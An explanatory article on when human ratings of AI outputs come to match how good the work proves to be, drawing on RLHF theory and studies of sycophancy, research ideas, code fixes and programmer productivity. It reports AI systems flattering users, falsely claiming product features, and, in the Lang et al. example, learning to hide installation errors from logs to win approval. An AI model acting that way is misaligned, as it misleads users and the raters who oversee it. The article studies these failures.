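# When human approval of AI outputs converges on the truth

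## What does it mean for approval to converge on the truth?

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. People rate a system's answers, or pick the better of two, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers like the ones they favoured. They often judge the work before anyone can know whether it is good. A forecast or a repair plan, for example, can look excellent on the day it arrives and fail a month later. Approval converges on the truth when it comes to match how good the work turns out to be. This can take minutes, or it may never happen. Economists have long studied a similar problem in share prices, which can stay far from what companies are worth.

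A shopper who wants an 8K television asks a store's chatbot which of three models to buy. The chatbot recommends one and says it has 8K. Glad to have an answer, the shopper immediately rates the advice four stars out of five and orders the television. It arrives a week later, and the picture is 4K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) simulated similar shops, and one of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of the options had 8K when neither did.

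The four-star rating is an *approval signal*, meaning any human judgment of an AI output that someone uses to rank, reward or select it. Other examples are a thumbs-up and a choice between two answers. The *outcome* is what happens when the shopper plugs in the television. The *ground truth* is the fact against which anybody could score the rating, in this case that the model does not have an 8K picture. In the shops that Liang and colleagues built, that fact was in a table of product features from the start, and the chatbot had access to the table but the customer did not. No such table exists yet for a forecast of next year's prices. *Resolution* is the moment when an outcome settles whether the advice was right.

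A person may never find out that the AI was wrong. If the chatbot had talked the shopper out of a television that did have 8K, the shopper would have had no television to check and would probably never have learned of the mistake. Or the shopper might own the 4K set for years and believe it is 8K. Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to analyze more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when they had acted on the AI's words against their own values, often with some expression of regret. They gave more than average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not found out.

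### From a rating to a change in behaviour

One shopper's four-star rating matters beyond that shopper because developers use such ratings to train language models, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how highly people will rate an answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

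For the reward model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, developers commonly ask people to choose between two answers to the same question and assume that the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a score r and puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

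1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. Suppose three people in four prefer a cheerful answer that wrongly promises 8K to a dull one admitting that none of the televisions has it. The scores that best fit those choices put the false answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The fitting uses only people's choices and doesn't check whether the televisions have 8K. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever raised the false answer's score. Because the reward model scores text without any information about the particular shopper, the habit can spread to questions about laptops and to customers who have never rated anything.

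OpenAI ran into this on a large scale in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards behind an update of its GPT-4o model. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. According to the company's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, even with people who had never rated a response. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the rollout began. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on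 short-term feedback".

### The gap and how long it lasts

Anyone who wants to know how long approval stays wrong needs approval and quality on the same scale. Call average approval at time t after delivery A(t), and call the quality that outcomes later reveal Q. The gap at time t is

G(t) = A(t) − Q,

which is positive when people think too well of the work and negative when they think too badly of it. *Convergence time* is how long after delivery it takes for the gap to come within some small tolerance of zero and stay there. The staying matters. A furious buyer may go from four stars to one over advice that deserved two, and pass the right answer on the way down.

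Liang and colleagues score the quality of a shopper's decision from −1 to 1. A purchase that fails the shopper's requirement scores −1, and no purchase scores 0. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. In their study with human participants, people who used a chatbot trained by ordinary RLHF gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 immediately after deciding. The researchers then told buyers whether the item met the requirement, and the average fell to 2.65. On a scale from −1 to 1, which Liang and colleagues use for their charts, these ratings become 0.37 and −0.18. The average decision quality was −0.16, so the average rating was 0.53 above it at first and about 0.02 below it after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement.

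That second figure is suspiciously neat, probably partly by accident. A person's neutral feeling about advice may not correspond exactly to how the scale scores not making a purchase, but the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 does not depend on that assumption.

Convergence took minutes in the study because the researchers supplied the outcome in the same session. In a real shop, it would take a week for the parcel to arrive, plus however long the buyer needs to notice. It could also happen before the parcel arrives if the shopper looks up the specification that evening.

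So far approval has meant an average over people. It can also mean one person's rating of one answer, or the reward that a model receives in training, and these need not move together. One shopper may always rate half a star too high and another half a star too low, while their average is exactly right. One shopper may discover that the picture is 4K and turn against the advice, while the average hardly moves because most of the others have not checked. Even if all of them discover it, the reward may not change. A reward model fitted to ratings from the day of the conversation will keep giving the false promise high scores until somebody collects new ratings and retrains it. (Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate.) Conversely, a developer who trained on the shop's record of returned goods might have a fairly accurate reward while customers kept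 giving four stars at the end of every chat. Only the reward changes the model, but a person deciding whether to trust the next recommendation cannot see it and relies on their own impression.

### What more raters can and cannot fix

Adding raters without waiting reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. If one rater is tired and another is in a good mood, their errors partly cancel in the average. The typical error from such independent causes shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so a hundred raters cut it to a tenth. Suppose that individual ratings scatter by one star, and that everybody also rates half a star too high because the answer sounds confident. A single rater is then typically off by about 1.1 stars, and the average of a hundred raters by 0.51, nearly all of it the shared half star. With ten thousand raters the error is 0.50,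 and adding more cannot bring it below the shared half star.

The shopping study has both kinds of error. About a hundred people used the RLHF chatbot, and their immediate ratings had a standard deviation of 0.94, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.09 in the average. When they learned the outcome, the average dropped by 1.09. Recruiting a thousand people would have reduced the uncertainty but not corrected the gap between the immediate and later ratings. Similarly, users in the small trial that OpenAI ran before its April release seemed to like the new model. They probably did, and a bigger trial would have confirmed that without showing whether their approval was warranted.

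A developer can reduce independent error in an afternoon by paying more raters, so it has little to do with time. A shared bias goes away only when the raters learn something they did not know, most obviously how things turned out.

### Taste and luck

For some qualities, approval has no later outcome to converge on. If one reader likes a wry birthday poem and another finds it cold, nothing that happens later will show which of them was right. Such qualities matter in RLHF, which Lambert describes as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He puts tasks with checkable answers under a separate, newer kind of training. The first reader may later stop liking the poem, but it would be odd to call the earlier opinion a mistake, because only the reader's taste has changed.

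In practice, it is hard to tell whether a problem concerns only a model's manner or also the soundness of its advice. Before the April update, some of OpenAI's expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The apparent problem of manner turned out to also concern whether people were getting sound advice.

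Even when there is an outcome to judge by, it can mislead, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Suppose 5 per cent of one maker's televisions arrive faulty and 20 per cent of another's, at the same price and with the same features. The first maker is plainly the better recommendation. Yet if one person buys from each maker, there is a 4 per cent chance that only the first maker's customer gets a faulty set. In 77 per cent of such pairs the two buyers fare alike, and a rater learns nothing by comparing their outcomes. With 400 buyers of each make, there would be about 20 faulty sets against about 80, and chance would be very unlikely to hide the difference. Liang and colleagues therefore define the user's prospects after an interaction as an *expected* utility, which is an average over everything that might follow, weighted by how likely it is, rather than the result of any single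 outcome. Q in the formula for the gap is an average of this kind.

Luck differs from *sentiment*, which is the part of a judgment that evidence about quality does not justify, whether too favourable or too harsh. For a single output,

approval − outcome = (approval − what the evidence supported) + (what the evidence supported − outcome).

The left-hand bracket is sentiment, and the right-hand bracket is what nobody could have known in advance. Suppose a shopper studies the fault statistics, reasonably expects a working set and gets a dud. Her approval differs greatly from the outcome, but none of that difference is sentiment. Over many purchases, the unforeseeable part averages out to about zero, but sentiment that people share does not. A researcher can therefore detect sentiment from a gap that keeps the same sign over hundreds of customers, but not from one customer's disappointment.

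Whether a rating is justified depends on whose evidence counts. The shopper who believed the false 8K claim had no evidence against it, so the four-star rating was reasonable given what the shopper knew, but it was unjustified given the store's own table of features. For training, it seems right to judge ratings against the wider evidence, because a mistaken reward reinforces the model's behavior just as strongly whether the rater's mistake was innocent or foolish.

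### Voting and weighing

Sentiment can move a share's price away from its *fundamental value*, which is what the share is worth given the payments it will make. Investors often quote Benjamin Graham on how the price returns to that value. *Warren Buffett's 1987 Shareholder Letter* quotes Graham, Buffett's former teacher, as saying that "in the short run, the market is a voting machine" but that "in the long run it is a weighing machine". *Warren Buffett's 1993 Shareholder Letter* repeats the line and adds that the vote requires "only money, not intelligence or emotional stability". Graham seems never to have published either version. Value Investing World's *Graham and Dodd quote* (2019) reports finding no written source, and Albert Bridge Capital's *Voting Machines and Weighing Machines* (2019) notes that the line is in neither of Graham's best-known books, though Buffett reportedly said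 that Graham often used the comparison in class. The 1940 edition of *Security Analysis*, which Graham wrote with David Dodd, instead says that the market is "not a weighing machine" but a voting machine, where people choose partly from reason and partly from emotion (passage reprinted by Value Investing World, 2013). Graham and Dodd also warn there that a wrong price may last "for an inconveniently long time", and that the value may have changed before the price catches up. The claim that the market weighs in the long run therefore rests on other people's recollections of Graham. People also disagree about how long the voting lasts. The Albert Bridge article recalls that the economist Merton Miller would accept the voting machine comparison for about five minutes, and mentions a friend who thinks that the market only ever votes. People also have less incentive to correct ratings of AI work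 than to correct share prices. A trader who knows that a share is overpriced can try to profit by betting against it, whereas a person who knows that a chatbot's answer is overrated usually gains nothing by correcting the score.

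## Do judgments of AI work change once results are known?

People often judge AI work differently, usually less favorably, after somebody carries it out and shows them the results. People who only live with the results are less likely to change their minds, and some still approve of the AI's advice after it has lost them money or ended a relationship. The clearest evidence of a change comes from research ideas, because experts can score an idea by reading it, while testing it takes weeks.

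### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) of Stanford University asked 49 researchers to write one idea each about prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing its instructions. The ideas covered seven topics. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 candidate ideas for each topic. About 5 per cent were not duplicates, and Claude compared these in pairs over five rounds to find the best. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style to hide their source. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart did no better than chance. Without knowing where the ideas came from, 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones, though perhaps a little less feasible.

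For the sequel, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers named the topics they preferred, and chance decided which idea they got. The AI had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19, but nobody told the researchers which kind they had. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. On average they spent 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who did not know the source of the ideas either, then scored the papers and the code. The average scores out of 10 were:

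| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, reviewers had to predict how effective each method would be, and they scored the AI's methods higher than the human ones, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, the AI's methods scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. The overall score fell by 1.98 for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ideas.

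The difference between those two falls is unlikely to be due to chance. If AI and human ideas really lost the same amount, a difference this large would appear in only about four of every thousand such studies. The final ranking is much less certain. Human ideas ended ahead on all four scales, but none of these leads is statistically significant when each idea counts once. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human lead was significant on every scale except novelty. But four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas, so counting each idea once seems right. The falls are clearer evidence than the final scores because they compare each idea with itself, which removes the large differences between ideas.

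### Why the scores fell

Many of the early reviewers had scored the ideas as if the experiments would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the method might not work at all. Scores given on that assumption will tend to be too high for any idea that can fail. After the experiments, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed. They also raised missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had thought of when reading only the proposal. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks brought no marked improvement over a basic prompt for empathy.

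Six of the AI ideas proposed having people rate the results, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. Some of the ideas had appealed to reviewers partly because of the experiments that were dropped. One had planned to involve native speakers of several languages, which an early reviewer called a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no human ratings. The researchers were responsible for these changes, not the AI, but when Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas, the scores for AI ideas still fell significantly further than those for human ideas.

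Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. In the full first study, the AI's lead was conclusive only in novelty, but among the 43 ideas that researchers later carried out, the AI led significantly on all four scales. The AI ideas in this smaller group may therefore have drawn somewhat generous reviewers the first time. Early and later scores were only weakly correlated on most scales, and the AI ideas that most excited the first panel tended to excite the second panel less.

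The later scores are still expert opinions, not ground truth. The reviewers saw the results and spent an average of 52 minutes reading, but nobody waited to see whether other researchers used the methods. Such opinions vary a good deal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would not have survived a second round. The early and late scores in the Stanford studies also came from different panels, so expert opinion changed as a whole, but individual experts did not necessarily change their minds.

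Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours each compared with 113 for the human ones. That might have hurt the AI ideas, although reviewers judged both kinds about equally faithful to the original plan and equally well coded. All the ideas concerned prompting, and the AI ones came from a June 2024 model that newer models have long since surpassed. How far the AI ideas' scores fell is therefore weak evidence about the ideas of a model from late 2026. The finding that experts misjudge ideas on paper will probably hold for longer, since it depends on the experts as well as the model.

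### Follow-ups with newer models and other judges

Several follow-ups from 2026 replaced the human reviewers with AI judges, which makes it easier to test many ideas but provides less evidence about human approval. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gave AI systems only the research literature up to a cutoff date, had them propose ideas, and then looked for matching papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if the matching papers drew many citations or appeared in good venues. An AI judge found no significant difference between ideas from a system that looked up earlier papers and ideas from one that did not, but the first system's ideas scored 2.5 times as high on later impact. Ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on impact, with a correlation of −0.29. However, the measure somewhat penalizes originality, because an idea so new that nobody publishes anything like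 it within 30 months gets no credit, however good it is.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. In ten of the pairs, a judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite. Giving the judge access to related papers did not prevent this. Because nobody tested the rewrites, we don't know whether those ten preferences were mistakes.

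That gap in the evidence is common. People rarely carry out work they rejected, so they learn which approved ideas failed but not which rejected ones would have succeeded. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by testing low-ranked ideas as well as high-ranked ones. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven new papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments in sets of five. Before any experiment ran, the models estimated how likely each was to pass a threshold they had chosen, and they ranked the experiments within each set. A separate AI then attempted all 415 and delivered results for 412.

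The forecasts were better than always guessing the average success rate. The rankings were less useful. An agent's favourite was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that three AI auditors later valued most, but Kanke could not show that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent had written down first. So even the models of October 2026 had limited foresight about their own proposals. The results also needed interpretation. Four sets included a test of the same claim about errors in text generation, and all three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. By the agents' own thresholds, however, three tests passed and one failed, because three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and the fourth had required 8.

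Kirgis and colleagues had researchers judge AI-written papers on questions the researchers had already studied themselves. The questions were the central ones from two papers the researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model usage to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without trouble, but they had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and built their papers on what was left.

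Some earlier judgments had been more favourable. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool, had recommended accepting early drafts, but the other AI reviewers were much harsher, and the agent's own review process never returned an acceptance. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Before the runs, twelve colleagues had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, with a median answer of 30 per cent. Two rejections are little evidence against that estimate. Most of the colleagues also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which proved too pessimistic.

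The original authors stood apart more because they had spent months on the same question than because time had passed. That work let them see quickly that an argument did not hold. They may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own way of answering the question. The study included only two papers, both bad, so it cannot show whether the harsher AI reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the same failures.

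### Code after people accept it

In software, there is a real delay between approving work and seeing the outcome, and both are recorded in writing. Programmers propose a change to a project as a *pull request*, and the project accepts it by merging it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed changes by five AI coding agents that were merged into popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025, to see which later needed repair. The study counted a repair only if human annotators, or an AI judge that agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, confirmed that it fixed that specific change.

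Within 30 days, 4.5 per cent of the agents' merged changes had needed such a fix. Over a shorter period for which human changes were also available, the figures were 3.7 per cent for agents and 2.3 per cent for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the first month's fixes came within a week, so when people find a fault in accepted code, they often find it soon. But the 30-day window misses faults that take longer to appear, and a change that nobody has fixed may be sound or may have a fault that nobody has found. The approval may also have meant little, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

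Two other 2026 studies found no such disadvantage. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked almost 650,000 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and found that people and agents changed AI-written lines somewhat later than human-written ones. The study counted any edit as a change, including improvements and rewrites, so code could last because it was good or because nobody worked on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined one company that had told its staff to double their output. It compared each author's AI-written changes with the same author's other changes from the same month. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general after AI-written changes, not especially busy with repairs. The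 study could link fixes to changes only by author and project, not by file, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues matched fixes to changes more carefully, so their finding of a higher rate for agents is more credible, at least for the agents of early 2025.

### Finishing the work without learning the answer

Knowing the results of AI-assisted work is not enough to judge AI's effect if nobody can see what the results would have been without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could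 use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 per cent. After finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

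The programmers learned surprisingly little from the experience. The measured times came from their own reports on each task, so they had supplied the evidence against their belief themselves. But each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Only the researchers could make that comparison, by averaging over hundreds of tasks. This is a good example of approval persisting despite the outcome, although the programmers were judging speed rather than code quality, and the result applies to a small group of experts working on large projects they knew very well.

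The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. METR began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 others. According to METR (2026), the returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain is likely to be larger. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. If so, belief and reality have moved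 closer together largely because the tools improved (Q rose towards A), not because anybody noticed the mistake.

It is unclear whether people now overestimate the gain. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that in March 2025, midway through the first trial, AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. That does not strictly conflict with the trial's result, because the respondents were not the trial's programmers and the estimate was of value, not speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remember the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

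### Users who keep approving

Evidence from Claude users is mixed. Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a classifier to find conversations in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions. For example, Claude might agree that relatives were conspiring against the user, call a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message ready to send. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

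The share fell below average where the classifier found signs that users had gone against their own values, but stayed above average where it found signs that they had come to believe something false. In its summary of the work, Anthropic calls this gap between how people see such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards "a core part of the challenge".

Some users did not change their minds after bad results. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which people had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or similar ideas. Some had sent hostile messages or ended relationships. The consequences included financial losses, isolation and legal trouble, but most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. An outcome corrects a judgment only if the person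 sees it as evidence against that judgment, and someone who thinks their family is plotting against them may well see a family quarrel as proof of the plot.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours such behaviour. They collected 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the high-scoring answers hardly changed how often Claude took over the user's judgment, so this reward model neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

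The ratings do not show anyone changing their mind, because Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, presumably mostly with different people, and did not follow users from one conversation to the next. A person who sent the break-up message, regretted it and never came back to say so would count as satisfied. Some of the contrast in ratings also comes from the method, because the classifier identified harm partly from remarks that tend to accompany a good or bad rating. It treated "I regretted it instantly" as a sign that a user had acted against their values, and people who write that are unlikely to press thumbs-up. It treated "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of false belief, though such remarks naturally go with a good rating. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do are probably more often delighted or angry than those who don't. The study is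 good evidence that people can approve of an AI that is misleading them, and weaker evidence that they change their judgment when they find out.

### The studies side by side

The studies differ widely in what counts as a first judgment and in how long it had to stand before better evidence came in.

| Study | First judgment | Later evidence | Time between | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
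| Si and colleagues | Experts scored AI ideas 5.38 overall and human ideas 4.60 | Other experts scored the finished projects 3.41 and 3.97 | About 103 hours of work within three months | Down for both, significantly further for AI |
| Jiang | An AI judge rated the novelty of ideas | Citations and venues of matching papers | Up to 30 months | Ideas rated more novel tended to do worse |
| Kanke | AI agents forecast and ranked their own experiments | Results of nearly all the experiments, judged by AI auditors | Up to 45 minutes of running time per attempt | Forecasts partly borne out; no clear benefit from the rankings |
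| Kirgis and colleagues | One AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts | The original authors scored the final papers 2 and 1 out of 6 | Days | Down |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Projects merged the agents' code | 4.5 per cent needed a confirmed fix | Up to 30 days, half of the fixes within a week | Down for a small share, larger than for human code |
| Becker and colleagues | Programmers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time | It cost them 19 per cent more, though they still believed it had saved 20 | The length of the trial | Belief hardly moved |
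| METR | Many programmers did not want to work without AI | Rough estimates of 18 and 4 per cent less time, probably too low | Not measured | Reality probably moved towards belief |
| Sharma and colleagues | Above-average approval where Claude risked distorting beliefs, values or actions | Signs in the conversation that harm had occurred | Not measured; different conversations | Lower after actions against the user's values, still high after false beliefs |

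## Why does approval depart from quality, and how does training widen the gap?

Approval departs from quality partly because people reward things other than quality and often see only some of the work. A developer who picks the outputs with the highest approval is therefore more likely to pick overrated ones. Training can widen the gap further by teaching a model to make the mistakes that raters miss.

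### What raises and lowers a rating

People rate AI replies more highly when the replies agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose disputes in which other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Some participants then read an AI reply that took the poster's side, and others read one that agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either sided with them or criticised them.

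Participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to return to it. After the live chats, people whose AI had taken their side scored 25 per cent higher on how right they felt and 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or make other amends.

Reddit votes are not ground truth, and in the live chats nobody knew who had been at fault. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so they cannot separate a bonus for agreement from a penalty for criticism. This hardly matters for training, because a reward model learns from the difference in approval between agreeable and critical replies. Agreeable replies are also common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Newer models have since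 replaced most of these.

A label can lower the rating of identical work. In one of the experiments, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had. Participants rated the same text about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale when they believed an AI had written it, and they trusted it less. But the label didn't noticeably improve their judgment, since the agreeable replies swayed their view of the dispute about as much either way.

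People also approve of flawed answers that sound assertive or run long, according to earlier findings cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a model that learned to write longer and worse answers after being trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Reward models can similarly overrate polished answers. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which fluent reasoning kept a high score even after researchers had corrupted some of its steps.

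Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If developers train a car that drives poorly on that preference, it may drive off the cliff. In a study, Dandekar and colleagues changed raters' preferences by priming them with different ideas of the system's abilities.

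### Judging from part of the work

A rater with none of these weaknesses can still misjudge work when part of it is hidden, a condition that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call *partial observability* in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The assistant can add a short command that stops error messages from reaching the log.

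Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4 points and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A failure with a hidden error is worth −3, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. An empty log means either that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, or that it failed and hid the error. The rater thinks an empty log has only a 10 per cent chance of being a hidden failure, and so values it at −0.3.

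| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Does not try | 0.00 | −0.30 |

Training on this rater's approval favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. Lang and colleagues call this result *deceptive inflation*. It occurs when the trained assistant's work looks better to the rater than the work of the assistant that would serve the user best, and the rater also overestimates it by more on average. Both conditions hold here, since the rater overestimates the hiding assistant's work by an average of 1.35 points and the open assistant's not at all, and the hiding assistant's work looks 0.85 points better.

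The definition does not require the assistant to intend anything. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out the system's internal reasoning. A system meets it if trial and error has led the system to behaviour that misleads people and earns approval. Emmons compares it to a child who wants to go out and play, so sweeps the dirt under the couch.

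A more suspicious rater would solve this problem. If the rater thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than two times in three, hiding errors would look worse than showing them. But suspicion can also distort training. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a distrustful rater assumes that the assistant skipped it. Training then favours an assistant that fills the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if training on such ratings favours a worse assistant over the truly best one, the favoured assistant must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that the supply of comparisons is unlimited, so collecting more of them would not help.

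The shopper who could not see the store's table of features was in this position, as is anyone who rates a forecast before its outcome is known.

### Why the best-rated output disappoints

Even if raters are right on average, the outputs they rate most highly will tend to be worse than they look. Measure approval A, quality Q and error e from their averages, and let A = Q + e. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), each with a variance of 1. An output with an approval of 2 could be excellent, or it could be ordinary and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for its expected quality, which here becomes

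E[Q | A = 2] = 2 × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e)) = 2 × 1/2 = 1.

An output that looks two points better than average is, on average, only one point better. About 8 per cent of outputs with that approval are as good as they look.

If raters' errors are independent, averaging over more raters nearly solves the problem. With a hundred raters, the variance of the average error falls to 0.01, and an output with an average approval of 2 has an expected quality of 1.98. If raters instead share half of the error variance, perhaps because they all like confident answers, a hundred raters raise the expected quality only to 1.33, and adding more hardly raises it further. If they share all of the error variance, adding raters doesn't help, and the expected quality stays at 1.

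These shared errors, such as a bonus for confident outputs, change which output gets the highest rating. The half star in the earlier example of star ratings went to every answer, so it made the average too high but didn't change the ranking.

Developers often have a model write many answers and keep the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. The more answers there are to choose from, the larger the winner's error tends to be. With the same variances as before, and one rater's approval deciding the winner, the averages are:

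| Outputs to choose from | Winner's approval | Winner's quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

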